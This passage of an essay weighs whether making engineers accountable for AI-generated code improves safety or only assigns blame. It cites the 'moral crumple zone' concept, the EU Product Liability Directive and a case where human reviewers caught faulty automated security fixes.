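Critics can object that holding people accountable for code they don't understand only settles whom to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An engineer who has a day to approve 50,000 lines is in that position. The engineer's signature would make the record look complete, and the company might stop looking for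 the rule or the deadline that caused the fault.

One argument for accountability is that people who will have to pay for a failure have a reason to check before it happens. Even without reading every line, they can order more tests, delay the release or refuse to sign off. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries and certain other harm caused by defective software, even if nobody was careless. If a manufacturer doesn't hand over relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court can presume that the product was defective. A company with no record of how AI agents made its program would find it harder to defend itself.

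But people who are formally responsible for code often don't check it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, silent approvals by reviewers doubled, and most kernel developers who use AI may be ignoring the disclosure rule. The reply is convincing only where the person who signs has the time to investigate and the authority to say no. For example, shortly after the merge, Bun's team prepared repairs for a list of security findings and dropped three that had been applied automatically, including one that would have made the program use freed memory. According to michaellady, a human reviewer caught these mistakes after the agents had missed them.
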